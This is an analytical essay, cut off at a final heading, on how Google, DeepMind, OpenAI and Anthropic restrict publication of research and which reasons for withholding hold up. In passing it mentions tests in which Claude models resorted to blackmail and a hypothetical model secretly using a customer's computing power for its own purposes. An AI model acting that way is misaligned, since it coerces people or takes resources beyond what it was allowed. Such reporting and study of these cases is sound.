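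The argument over the content continued into February 2021, when Dean told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's work to reduce emissions. Gebru defended the citation and said that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same paper. If the number was wrong, Dean had a fair scientific objection. But conference reviewers exist partly to catch such errors, and authors can correct one number without retracting a paper. Demanding a retraction after the company had approved the paper is harder to explain as quality control.

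Dave and Dastin could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the "sensitive topics" review, though her case is sometimes treated as an example of it. Her case does show that people outside Google's ordinary review could reopen a decision after a paper was approved, and that the author might not get to read their objections.

A version of the paper still appeared online early in 2021, without any Google affiliation and with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. Mitchell, whom Google fired that February for moving electronic files out of the company, said she had removed her name because the company ordered her to. The paper also had authors outside Google, who could publish it without Google's permission. A strategy memo written entirely by employees from confidential data could not be published this way.

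Google promised changes at a staff meeting that month, according to a recording Reuters heard. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. The company was testing a questionnaire to help scientists judge a project's risks and navigate the reviews, and planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June. Executives also said that most papers would need no extra vetting. That may well have helped researchers with uncontroversial papers, but it left largely unclear how Google would treat the next study of bias in one of its products.

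### DeepMind's rules since 2025

DeepMind had a reputation as the more academic part of the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Under the new rules, DeepMind could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives this as a maximum, while other outlets describe it as a fixed period. Authors also had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish; TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* refers to "several approval steps". DeepMind did not release some papers at all.

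DeepMind reportedly held back more than trade secrets. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays accounts of DeepMind holding back work in which Google's models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily adds that the company sometimes blocked papers about flaws in other firms' systems to avoid looking "hostile". Withholding research on a rival's flaws doesn't obviously give Google a competitive advantage, so someone at DeepMind seems to have been worried about quarrels and bad publicity as well as giving away methods.

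Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher at the company as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, made a similar claim about AlphaFold. Her example is weaker because the reported embargo covered strategic work on generative AI, which might not have included a system for predicting protein structures.

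DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said it was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, and that it still shared hundreds of papers a year. Google had used a similar defence in 2020, when Dean said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. But a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still block the ones that embarrass it. To judge either defence, outsiders would need to know how many papers staff submitted, how many the company refused, and why.

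There is no public sign that DeepMind has since withdrawn or loosened the rules. Nolan described them in August 2026 without mentioning any later change. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reported a Google spokesperson's statement that month that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, but that doesn't settle who approves papers. It is also unclear who now reviews the work of the responsibility team that Google moved to global affairs.

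DeepMind still appears to publish some policy analysis. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page lists "Economic Policy for AGI", dated 16 September 2026, well after the stricter rules came in. The page doesn't show whether DeepMind delayed the paper for six months or cut a section from it. Readers also can't use the list to check the claim about hundreds of papers a year, because DeepMind calls the 269 publications on it a selection.

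The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher," one person told the Financial Times, and ITdaily relays that some scientists left directly because of the restrictions. Zeki Data, a company that tracks where AI researchers work, calculated that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

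The evidence that publication rules caused researchers to leave DeepMind is weak. Current and former employees also told Nolan about large pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous year, 14% went to OpenAI, where some staff were also complaining about publication, so those researchers probably had other reasons to move.

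### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic describe

No comparable set of documents has come out of OpenAI. Outsiders know about its general review practice mostly from current and former staff, who disagree with one another.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published most of its safety work and should do more to release it. He had seen many people working on practical dangers, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer on the possibility of AI seeking power for itself. The OpenAI employee who had met no resistance replied in the online discussion that the company published most of its research on risks to human survival, but that there wasn't much of it. If so, the unpublished work was mostly about practical dangers, and the two may have been describing the same situation.

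They may also have been lucky or unlucky in their projects. Another person in the discussion, who had worked at OpenAI, reported resistance to publishing research on extreme risks in several projects. The employee then conceded that their own experience was probably unusual, and said trusted colleagues had told them of cases where the company had blocked someone. These accounts suggest that a determined researcher, or one with a sympathetic manager, could publish work at OpenAI that another researcher couldn't.

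The most relevant account for strategy and governance work comes from a former policy researcher at the company, who said in 2025 that publishing had become harder over the previous few years and required more approvals. The researcher said it was especially difficult to publish work that described a policy problem without offering a solution. People who worked on OpenAI's economic studies later made related complaints.

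A preference for solutions would exclude much of this kind of research, even though it is good management in many offices. A forecast that AI will soon automate a profession presents a problem without a solution, as does a threat model showing how someone could misuse a system. The researcher with the one-year estimate might not know what governments should do with the time, but governments would still want the estimate. But this description comes from one anonymous person, and it may reflect the habits of a few reviewers more than a company rule.

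A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, so its experience may not be a good guide to current practice. The former staff member also said that breakthroughs tended to spread informally between people at different labs. This could keep some researchers close to the labs from repeating work, but it doesn't help a legislator or a university in another country.

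The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable but even more limited. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff said that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The person who had asked the question got the impression that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits against commercial costs and the risk of misuse, and leaned towards publishing. In 2025 the lead researcher who described weighing effort against usefulness also said that researchers at Anthropic were generally very free to publish.

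Some of what Anthropic has published supports this. In 2025 it released tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail, which predictably led to bad press, so it does not block every embarrassing result. However, both researchers were talking about safety research, and about their own employer. Neither account covers the Anthropic Institute, which did not exist yet, or the strategy memos that the Institute's forecasters now write.

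Most publication review policies are unpublished, so the table relies heavily on what employees chose to disclose. Google had more researchers who expected academic freedom, and some of them gave reporters drafts and emails. OpenAI and Anthropic might look worse if outsiders had equally good records of their decisions, so this evidence doesn't show that Google is the most restrictive of the three.

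| Company | Known rule or practice | Source | Date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Researchers consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing "sensitive topics" | Dave and Dastin | December 2020 | Strong for 2020: internal pages, correspondence and several employees. Current status unclear |
| Google | A questionnaire guides projects through review; most papers need no extra vetting | Dastin and Dave | February 2021 | Strong that executives promised it; little on the results |
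| Google DeepMind | Embargo of up to six months on "strategic" generative AI papers; several approvals; some papers blocked | Financial Times, via ITdaily and The Next Web | April 2025 | Fairly strong: seven insiders, and DeepMind acknowledged a change. Text of the rules not public |
| OpenAI | Policy papers need more approvals than before, and problems without solutions are harder to publish | One former policy researcher | 2025 | Weak: a single anonymous account |
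| OpenAI | No general rule known for research on extreme risks; some staff met resistance and others did not | Current and former staff | 2025 | Moderate that experiences differ; weak on how often papers are blocked |
| Anthropic | Safety research may come out despite commercial costs, with decisions made case by case | Two Anthropic researchers | 2023 and 2025 | Weak: anonymous employees, and nothing specific to strategy work |

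## Which reasons for withholding hold up

Whether DeepMind's six-month embargo is justified for a given paper depends on what the delay prevents. Companies usually give broad reasons for withholding work, such as safety or competition, and outsiders rarely see the paper. Outsiders can still ask who would be harmed if a paper of that kind were published, and whether cutting a few pages would prevent the harm. Some reasons protect the public, others protect the company, and the several that protect both are hard to argue about.

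### Information that helps someone do harm

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied much of the vocabulary for the worry about misuse. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because an attacker could use it directly. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details, because a capable team that knows fission bombs work can set out to fill in the rest.

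The attention hazard is the category that matters most for strategy and governance staff. An attacker has too many possible methods to investigate them all, so a report that picks out the most damaging ones saves a long search, even if every fact in it was already public. The better people who write threat models are at finding society's weak points, the more their work would help an attacker.

But Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover a company that loses a trade secret to a rival or suffers an expensive embarrassment. Bostrom even notes that a criminal faces an information hazard, from his own point of view, when someone might tell the police where he is. So calling a document an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it. Someone still has to say who would be harmed and whether that person has any claim to protection. Bostrom didn't try to weigh these harms against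 the benefits of information, and he thought the best response in many cases was to do nothing.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to do some of the weighing by asking whether publishing a piece of research would help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves.

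Whether publishing a danger helps defenders depends first on whether they already knew about it. If they didn't, publication helps only if a remedy exists and they can deploy it widely at a bearable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publishing a flaw tends to be safer once the software's maker has had time to repair it.

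Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to switch to locks that had no master key. Nuclear research is worse still, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. AI can exploit social habits that are difficult to change. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake speech might help, but it would have to run on private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people as fake.

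Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and set aside the common argument that secrecy is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. That is a good rule, but it can also count against secrecy. The public may lose little if one lab keeps its forecast private, but if every lab does so, governments have no forecasts from people who have seen the unreleased models.

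Shevlane and Dafoe considered mainly deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress. They described their framework as one input to a decision, and noted that openness lets outsiders see which projects a lab is running and hold it to account. They also pointed out that researchers can release basic results without the code, or give certain tools only to other scientists. The misuse argument is therefore usually a reason to cut or restrict part of a document, and a company needs further justification to withhold all of it.

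### From OpenAI's Charter to GPT-2

The misuse argument was part of OpenAI's official thinking by 2018, when its Charter predicted less traditional publishing. In the same sentence, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". The Charter therefore gives a reason to publish less about how to build powerful AI but more of the work that governance and strategy staff do. Citing the first half of the sentence to justify withholding a policy paper contradicts the second half. It isn't clear how closely OpenAI still follows the sentence, since it now says that five newer principles, including "democratization" and "resilience", guide its work.

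The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but didn't immediately release the trained weights of the larger versions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and other people need them to run it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news articles. It released more capable versions in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

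Other researchers used ideas from computer security to argue against the delay. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it thought defenders needed to study what an attacker might use. The team published the code and at first shared the larger models' weights only with researchers who asked by email, then released them openly several months later. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, initially criticised OpenAI for treating such models as dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they had dangers but called these a reason for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a determined attacker could do the same.

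In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane used this episode to study how concerns about risk can change the way researchers share AI. He interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. AI researchers normally put their code and models online so that others can check and build on them, and Shevlane found that this custom gave new controls an "insecure footing". Staged release works only if nobody else builds and releases the same thing, and OpenAI had no authority over the people who reproduced GPT-2, one of whom was an undergraduate.

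OpenAI had more control over GPT-3, the next model, because it gave researchers and developers access through an online platform. Shevlane still thought that attempts to control the sharing of AI research had made slow progress overall. He didn't try to establish whether the dangers were as serious as OpenAI feared, so his interviews are better evidence of how the misuse argument caught on than of whether it was right about GPT-2.

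GPT-2 is also a poor precedent for withholding analysis. OpenAI held back a working system but told the public what it could do and why the company was worried. In Shevlane's account, AI systems used to leave the lab with "diplomatic immunity" because people treated them as scientific knowledge when they were machines that anyone could run. Labs can make the opposite mistake by handling a memo about a model as cautiously as the model itself.

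### Help to competitors

One version of the competition argument appeals to the public interest, not only the lab's own. Bostrom makes it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose several developers are racing to build very advanced AI. If the leader publishes its code and scientific ideas, its rivals catch up, and it can no longer take a few months for a safety measure without falling behind. Secrecy might preserve enough of a lead for the developer to be careful.

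This reason for withholding holds up only if the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. A company that keeps its methods secret and then releases its products as fast as it can benefits commercially from secrecy without benefiting the public. Outsiders would need to know something about the company's plans to tell which it is doing.

Bostrom also made exceptions to the argument. He thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations, and that it was desirable to let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Much strategy work is about plans and goals. The public has a strong claim to see at least the conclusion of a memo on what the lab would do if its rivals refused to slow down, but the lab can reasonably keep its schedule for buying chips private.

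Bostrom called his analysis preliminary. He wrote it when most leading developers published a lot of their research, and he was mainly asking whether they should become a little more open. The labs have since become more secretive, so his doubts about more openness give less support to their current secrecy.

Safety research can also be hard to separate from commercially useful methods. Researchers developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make AI behave as intended, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. A lab could sincerely have worried that publishing this work would help its competitors, even though the work was partly meant to improve safety.

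### Safety hoarding

A lab can also have the opposite motive and withhold a paper because it would make rival products safer. Safety hoarding means keeping useful safety research private for commercial gain. The lab may gain a selling point that competitors lack, or avoid bad press or new regulation. Nobody outside the labs knows how common this is, but there is better evidence from another industry that sells AI.

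*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why self-driving vehicle companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. The researchers interviewed 12 people who worked on self-driving vehicles, each at a different company. All 12 agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained about the number of autonomous cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to "just collect the same data over and over".

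Earlier research had emphasised obstacles such as privacy. The interviewees recognised the problem but thought companies could deal with it, and most already blurred faces in their recordings. Sandhaus and colleagues suggested that privacy might be a distraction or an excuse. The interviewees worried more that a rival could learn from crash records which events a company considers dangerous, how its sensors and software work, and where its cars still fail.

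The companies had also spent a lot of money on the data. One interviewee described a labelling department of 600 to 700 people. Employees accepted that road safety was a public good, but they regarded the knowledge they had extracted from the records as private property. "The data is the new gold," one said. Hauke Sandhaus also explained in Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could* that a company with data on a crash can more easily train its AI to avoid the same error.

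This doesn't prove that AI labs behave the same way. The study was small, the researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and the interviewees had a Western point of view. If anything, the people who agreed to talk may have been more open than their colleagues. But they had direct experience of the work, and their account explains how employees can sincerely believe in safety while helping to keep safety knowledge from everyone else.

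Someone choosing a driverless taxi cares a great deal about whether it will crash. A business choosing a chatbot cares whether it leaks data or gives false answers, but gains very little by picking the supplier that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because that risk falls on everyone. Labs therefore have a stronger commercial reason to withhold techniques that make products reliable than to withhold research on catastrophic risks. The two overlap, though. If a model secretly uses a customer's computing power for its own purposes, that costs the customer money and also gives everyone else reason to worry about how such models might behave.

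Sandhaus and colleagues recommended separating knowledge that companies must share for safety from design details they could keep private. A lab could make the same separation, but it would be a poor judge of what to share because it profits from keeping more private.

### Lawsuits and investors

If a company publishes a study showing that its product can cause harm, people later harmed by it may use the study as evidence that the company knew. The vehicle employees similarly worried that their crash records could raise difficult questions about whether the company or a driver was at fault. A lawyer who asks a researcher to remove a careless statement about legal responsibility may be helping everyone.

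Keeping a memo private may not protect a company legally, because courts can often order it to hand over internal documents. The company may look worse if it knew about a danger and concealed it. Legal fear is most damaging when it discourages staff from writing the memo at all, because then the company's own decision-makers don't get the analysis either. Legal risk is a good reason for lawyers to check how researchers word their claims, but a much weaker reason to stop them from investigating.

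Securities rules are a more specific concern. An internal forecast that AI will soon do most of a lab's research could move the lab's share price. Bostrom notes that someone who learns early that a market-changing technology has become feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge. American rules restrict listed companies from giving favoured investors important information before everyone else, and they limit what a company may say to promote itself around a sale of shares. The law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but not for statements made in connection with a first public offering. A lab about to list its shares therefore has a real reason to be careful with predictions.

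These rules mostly affect when and how a company speaks. A company can avoid informing some investors before others by publishing to everyone at once. An offering may justify delaying a forecast for some months, but not for years. The rules also apply to good news, so if executives keep giving interviews about how quickly their models will improve, it is hard to believe that securities law alone prevents their staff from publishing a gloomier estimate.

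### Candour inside the company

People write differently when they expect strangers to read it. A governance researcher who thinks her lab's safeguards are inadequate may say so plainly to six colleagues but soften or omit the criticism in public. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve decided to publish detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings, members seemed less willing to dissent, and the quality of the debate appeared to fall. The transcripts come out about five years after each meeting, so even a long embargo may not be enough to make people speak freely.

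This is a serious argument, and it applies to AI labs at least as much as to central banks. A risk assessment is much less useful if the people writing it are thinking about headlines. But transcripts attach every doubt to a named person. A lab can instead publish a finished analysis without the emails and internal debates behind it, and report that some staff disagreed without naming them. The system cards OpenAI has promised don't have to mention disagreement at all.

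Selective release can also make staff less candid. If managers read every private memo and publish only the ones they like, ambitious staff will soon notice which conclusions get published. A fixed rule for releasing conclusions might leave staff freer to say what they think, because managers could no longer choose flattering memos over unflattering ones.

### Talks with governments and rivals

Labs negotiate with governments over new laws, and some now want agreements with their rivals on when to slow down. Bostrom doesn't discuss such talks, but his idea of a commitment hazard is relevant. This is the risk that information will weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. In his example, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so the other driver has good reason to give way. He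 also suggests that the superpowers may have kept parts of their Cold War strategy ambiguous for related reasons.

A lab might tell its competitors that it will pause only if they do. If it then published a memo concluding that it should pause anyway, the others would have less reason to agree. Keeping the memo secret could help bring about a joint pause, which would benefit the public. The public would also benefit if a lab's warning to a government about a weakness that criminals haven't found yet stayed confidential.

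The argument is weaker when the lab is bargaining against a regulator. Suppose a lab offers to accept an outside audit every two years, while an internal memo shows it could accept one every six months. Publishing the memo would hurt the lab's position, but the regulator is supposed to represent the public, which might prefer more frequent audits. The lab may be entitled to withhold the memo as a bargaining tactic, but it shouldn't call that a safety measure.

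In either case, the lab mainly needs to keep its fallback position secret, and only until the talks end. It could still publish the evidence on what its models can do. Legislators can't negotiate sensibly over a danger if one side has most of the facts about it.

### Bad publicity

Companies seldom admit that they withheld something because it was embarrassing, but this reason has a respectable version. A lab that publishes an alarming test of its own model gets bad press, as Anthropic did over its blackmail experiments, and labs that never ran the test avoid it. If a careful company loses customers to less careful rivals because it was honest, the public may end up worse off. Bostrom notes that much of the value of many firms is their reputation, and that an embarrassment can cost billions of dollars.

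This reason gets stronger as the finding gets worse, so a company that followed it consistently would publish its minor problems and hide the serious ones. Bostrom, who takes the dangers of information very seriously, warns that policies restricting it have often served special interests. He quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they come to see publication as dangerous. Outsiders cannot rule out self-interest when the people recommending secrecy are the ones whose mistakes it would hide.

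Publishing more is sometimes the better remedy for a misleading headline. A lab could release the test alongside comparable results from other models and explain how artificial the situation was. It would be better still if every lab had to publish the same kind of result, so that none would suffer for going first. Suppression can also backfire, because people tend to take more interest in a text when someone is trying to hide it. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru brought her paper far more readers than most conference papers get.

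### The cost of writing for the public

The most common reason for withholding research may be that staff lack the time to turn a memo into a paper. Preparing data for release can take even longer than writing, because someone has to remove private details and explain what each measurement means.

But letting researchers publish should make it easier for a lab to hire good people. Bostrom points out that AI researchers prefer employers who allow it, because publishing helps them build a reputation. A lab can also save effort by releasing a rough note labeled as rough. This works better for a technical result than for a strategy memo, since journalists may report even a tentative memo as company policy.

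It should be possible to tell when a company is using the time it takes to write up a study only as a pretext for withholding it. Unflattering studies don't generally take longer to write up than flattering ones, so if a company keeps finding time only for the flattering ones, lack of time can't be the real explanation. But to check this, outsiders would need to know which studies the company had dropped.

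### Three documents

Labs can present the misuse argument as being for everyone's benefit more easily than any other reason for withholding, so it matters how much withholding it can justify. The argument applies very differently to three invented documents. The verdicts on these documents extend the theory, and neither Bostrom nor Shevlane and Dafoe have endorsed them.

The first example is a threat model for a biological attack, which describes which steps in making and spreading a pathogen an AI model could help with, where amateurs usually fail, and which safeguards are easiest to get around. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. A state weapons programme may already know most of what is in such a document, but there are probably many more people who could follow it than could write it. It is also a clear attention hazard, because it shows an attacker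 where to concentrate.

Publishing the scenarios wouldn't help defenders much. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. The lab could also privately tell the few people who most need the details, such as health agencies, companies that make DNA to order and safety staff at other labs. The case for keeping the scenarios secret is therefore strong.

The risk of helping an attacker doesn't justify withholding the whole document, though. An attacker learns very little from the fact that the lab tested its model, how many experts took part, or which risk tier the model reached. OpenAI already publishes its tiers for biological weapons without including detailed scenarios. Keeping the scenarios secret also prevents independent scientists from pointing out a step that the lab's staff got wrong. Letting a few of them read the full version would reduce that problem.

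There is a mixed case for withholding a forecast of when AI will do most of the research on its own successors. Suppose the forecast contains an estimated date, measurements of how much faster the lab's engineers now work, and an explanation of how they achieved the speedup. A terrorist can't do much with a date. Rival developers are more worrying readers. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also apply to people who do harm through negligence or because they put other goals first, and a lab that cuts corners in a race would fit that description. The explanation of methods could directly help such a lab, so there is a good reason to withhold that part.

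Publishing even the date could encourage others to try. Leading labs are probably measuring their own progress already and would learn little from it, but a company further behind, or a government without its own frontier lab, might decide to spend more. A government might also respond to a warning by speeding up its own country's developers.

But publishing the forecast would give people more time to prepare, and laws, inspections and international agreements take years. With the master keys, a slow remedy was a reason for caution, because publication gave burglars a new method before anyone could change the locks. Here the labs are already speeding up their research, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. If the danger is coming anyway, a slow remedy makes an early warning more useful. On balance, the lab should publish the estimated date, with its uncertainty and enough of the measurements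 for others to judge it, and withhold the methods.

The misuse argument is weakest for a study of job losses. Suppose a lab uses records of how customers use its models to estimate which occupations will shrink. It is hard to say who would misuse the study. An employer might use it to decide whom to dismiss, but the lab's own sales staff already tell employers which tasks its models can do. The lab also can't appeal to Shevlane and Dafoe, because they explicitly left unemployment out of their analysis. Workers choosing what to train for and governments planning benefits could use the findings, and they have no comparable data of their own.

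The lab also has to protect its customers' privacy, although the vehicle companies' experience suggests that it can usually do so. It might fear that wrong estimates will alarm people for nothing, but outside economists could help find the errors if they could see the work. The remaining reason is mostly fear of bad publicity and political trouble. That reason is especially awkward for OpenAI, since "universal prosperity" is one of its five principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the new principles put more weight on social and economic questions, such as who benefits from automation.

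Bostrom expected the economic gains from AI to greatly outweigh any harm to workers in the near and medium term. But he reached that view by assuming, as a first approximation, that AI would continue the long history of automation. The labs' usage data could help show whether that assumption still holds, and a study suggesting it doesn't would be one of the most important to publish.

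## Researchers who said OpenAI limited what they could publish

OpenAI employs economists who could do a study of job losses like this one, but some of its former staff came to doubt that the company would let them publish it. Four sets of complaints from people who worked on governance, policy and economics at OpenAI became public through reports and statements between August 2024 and April 2026. These are the best documented disputes of their kind at a lab other than Google. Reporters obtained a draft from Google's researchers along with the changes reviewers wanted, but nobody has produced similar evidence from OpenAI.

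Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage spoke under their own names. The press learned of Tom Cunningham's views from his colleagues. The most detailed complaint concerns five lines of economic and social research and comes from anonymous sources, but the executive they blamed responded on the record.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's "chilling effect"

Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an exit contract that would have stopped him criticising the company. That August he told Fortune that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety, which means preventing catastrophes caused by very capable future systems, and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

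He believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what the company considered fit to publish.

These accounts are on the record but very general. Goldman's article doesn't identify a paper that OpenAI blocked or a person who blocked it. But a chilling effect may not leave any blocked papers, because researchers who expect trouble choose another subject. Kokotajlo suggested how that could happen when he warned of groupthink. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. This is plausible but almost impossible for an outsider to check.

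Kokotajlo also had wider disagreements with OpenAI. He had called the race to build AGI reckless. After the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, Kokotajlo felt that Altman and Greg Brockman were consolidating power. He and a former colleague wrote that OpenAI's objections to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, did "not seem in good faith". He could still be right about publication, but his disillusionment might have made him more likely to interpret slow review as censorship.

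OpenAI didn't comment before the article came out. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial. In the statement as Goldman reported it, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that lobbyists had a say in publication.

### Miles Brundage and the end of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage's account is more persuasive, partly because he was much less angry. He spent over six years at OpenAI, where he became head of policy research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In that job he advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable AI. He had also helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, so he understood their purpose.

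Brundage announced his departure in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He accepted that some limits were reasonable in industry but said he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's, and that "for me the constraints have become too much."

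This suggests that limits on publishing could tighten even if nobody set out to hide anything. When OpenAI was a small research organisation, a policy paper by its staff was just another paper. Once OpenAI was famous, a legislator or an investor might read such a paper as company policy, so more departments would want to review it before publication. Each department could have a sensible concern, and the author would have to satisfy all of them.

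Limits on publishing were only one of Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI, and he couldn't say which mattered most. He wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He also wanted time for problems that affect the whole industry, and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his later work.

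The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, concluded more harshly that OpenAI had policed Brundage's publications too strictly. It also suggested that he might have softened his criticism to avoid discouraging safety-minded people from working there. That is possible, but he told colleagues in his farewell message that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. He was talking about speaking up inside the company, though, and a company can tolerate internal criticism while tightly controlling what it publishes.

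In the same post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, the executives largely agreed on a judgement that matters a great deal to governments, and the public heard it plainly from an employee who was leaving.

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. Its economists, until recently a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Other staff joined various teams, and Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to a Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building. Fortune (2024) treated the closure as a further sign that OpenAI was shifting its attention away from safety. However, reorganising a team when its leader resigns is fairly normal, and some of the work evidently continued.

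Not all of the team's work continued elsewhere at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who resigned soon afterwards, thanked OpenAI for having supported a neglected and "slightly weird" kind of policy research. But with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could no longer see a place for herself to do it there. Her account suggests that some of this research was lost for reasons other than publication review.

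### Tom Cunningham and the economists

The economists had published awkward findings before. In 2023 Mishkin and three co-authors estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. They measured which tasks the technology could speed up and did not predict job losses, but the number was still alarming, and they offered no plan for dealing with the consequences.

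Cunningham joined the economic research team after working as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. He left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises a Wired report from that December, which said he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other team member had left in recent months.

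Cunningham declined to comment to Wired. The magazine relied on anonymous sources for the message and for the claim that OpenAI had become warier of publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Cunningham now works at METR, where his staff biography, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions his research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT but not why he left. He certainly left OpenAI, and the phrase about advocacy is probably accurate, but outsiders can't tell which papers he had in mind or what happened to them.

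Wired also obtained a staff memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns raised by Cunningham's exit. Kwon didn't want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, and people expect it to take responsibility for the results, so it should build solutions as well as point out problems. OpenAI disputes that its economists had turned into advocates. A spokesperson told Wired that the economics team does rigorous analysis, including of where AI may cause disruption.

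Kwon's memo is stronger evidence than most in these disputes, because a senior executive wrote it for employees and didn't need to impress the public. Although the memo doesn't ban publishing problems without solutions, a reviewer who had read it would have an obvious reason to respond to a draft predicting heavy job losses by asking what the company proposed to do about them. The former policy researcher described much the same preference from the author's side in 2025, complaining that such papers were especially hard to publish.

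Kwon has a point about responsibility. If a chemical company found that its factory was polluting a river, few people would be satisfied if it only published a paper about it. But they would be angrier if the company kept the finding to itself until it had designed a filter, because publishing would at least let people downstream know to stop drinking the water.

### Five lines of study

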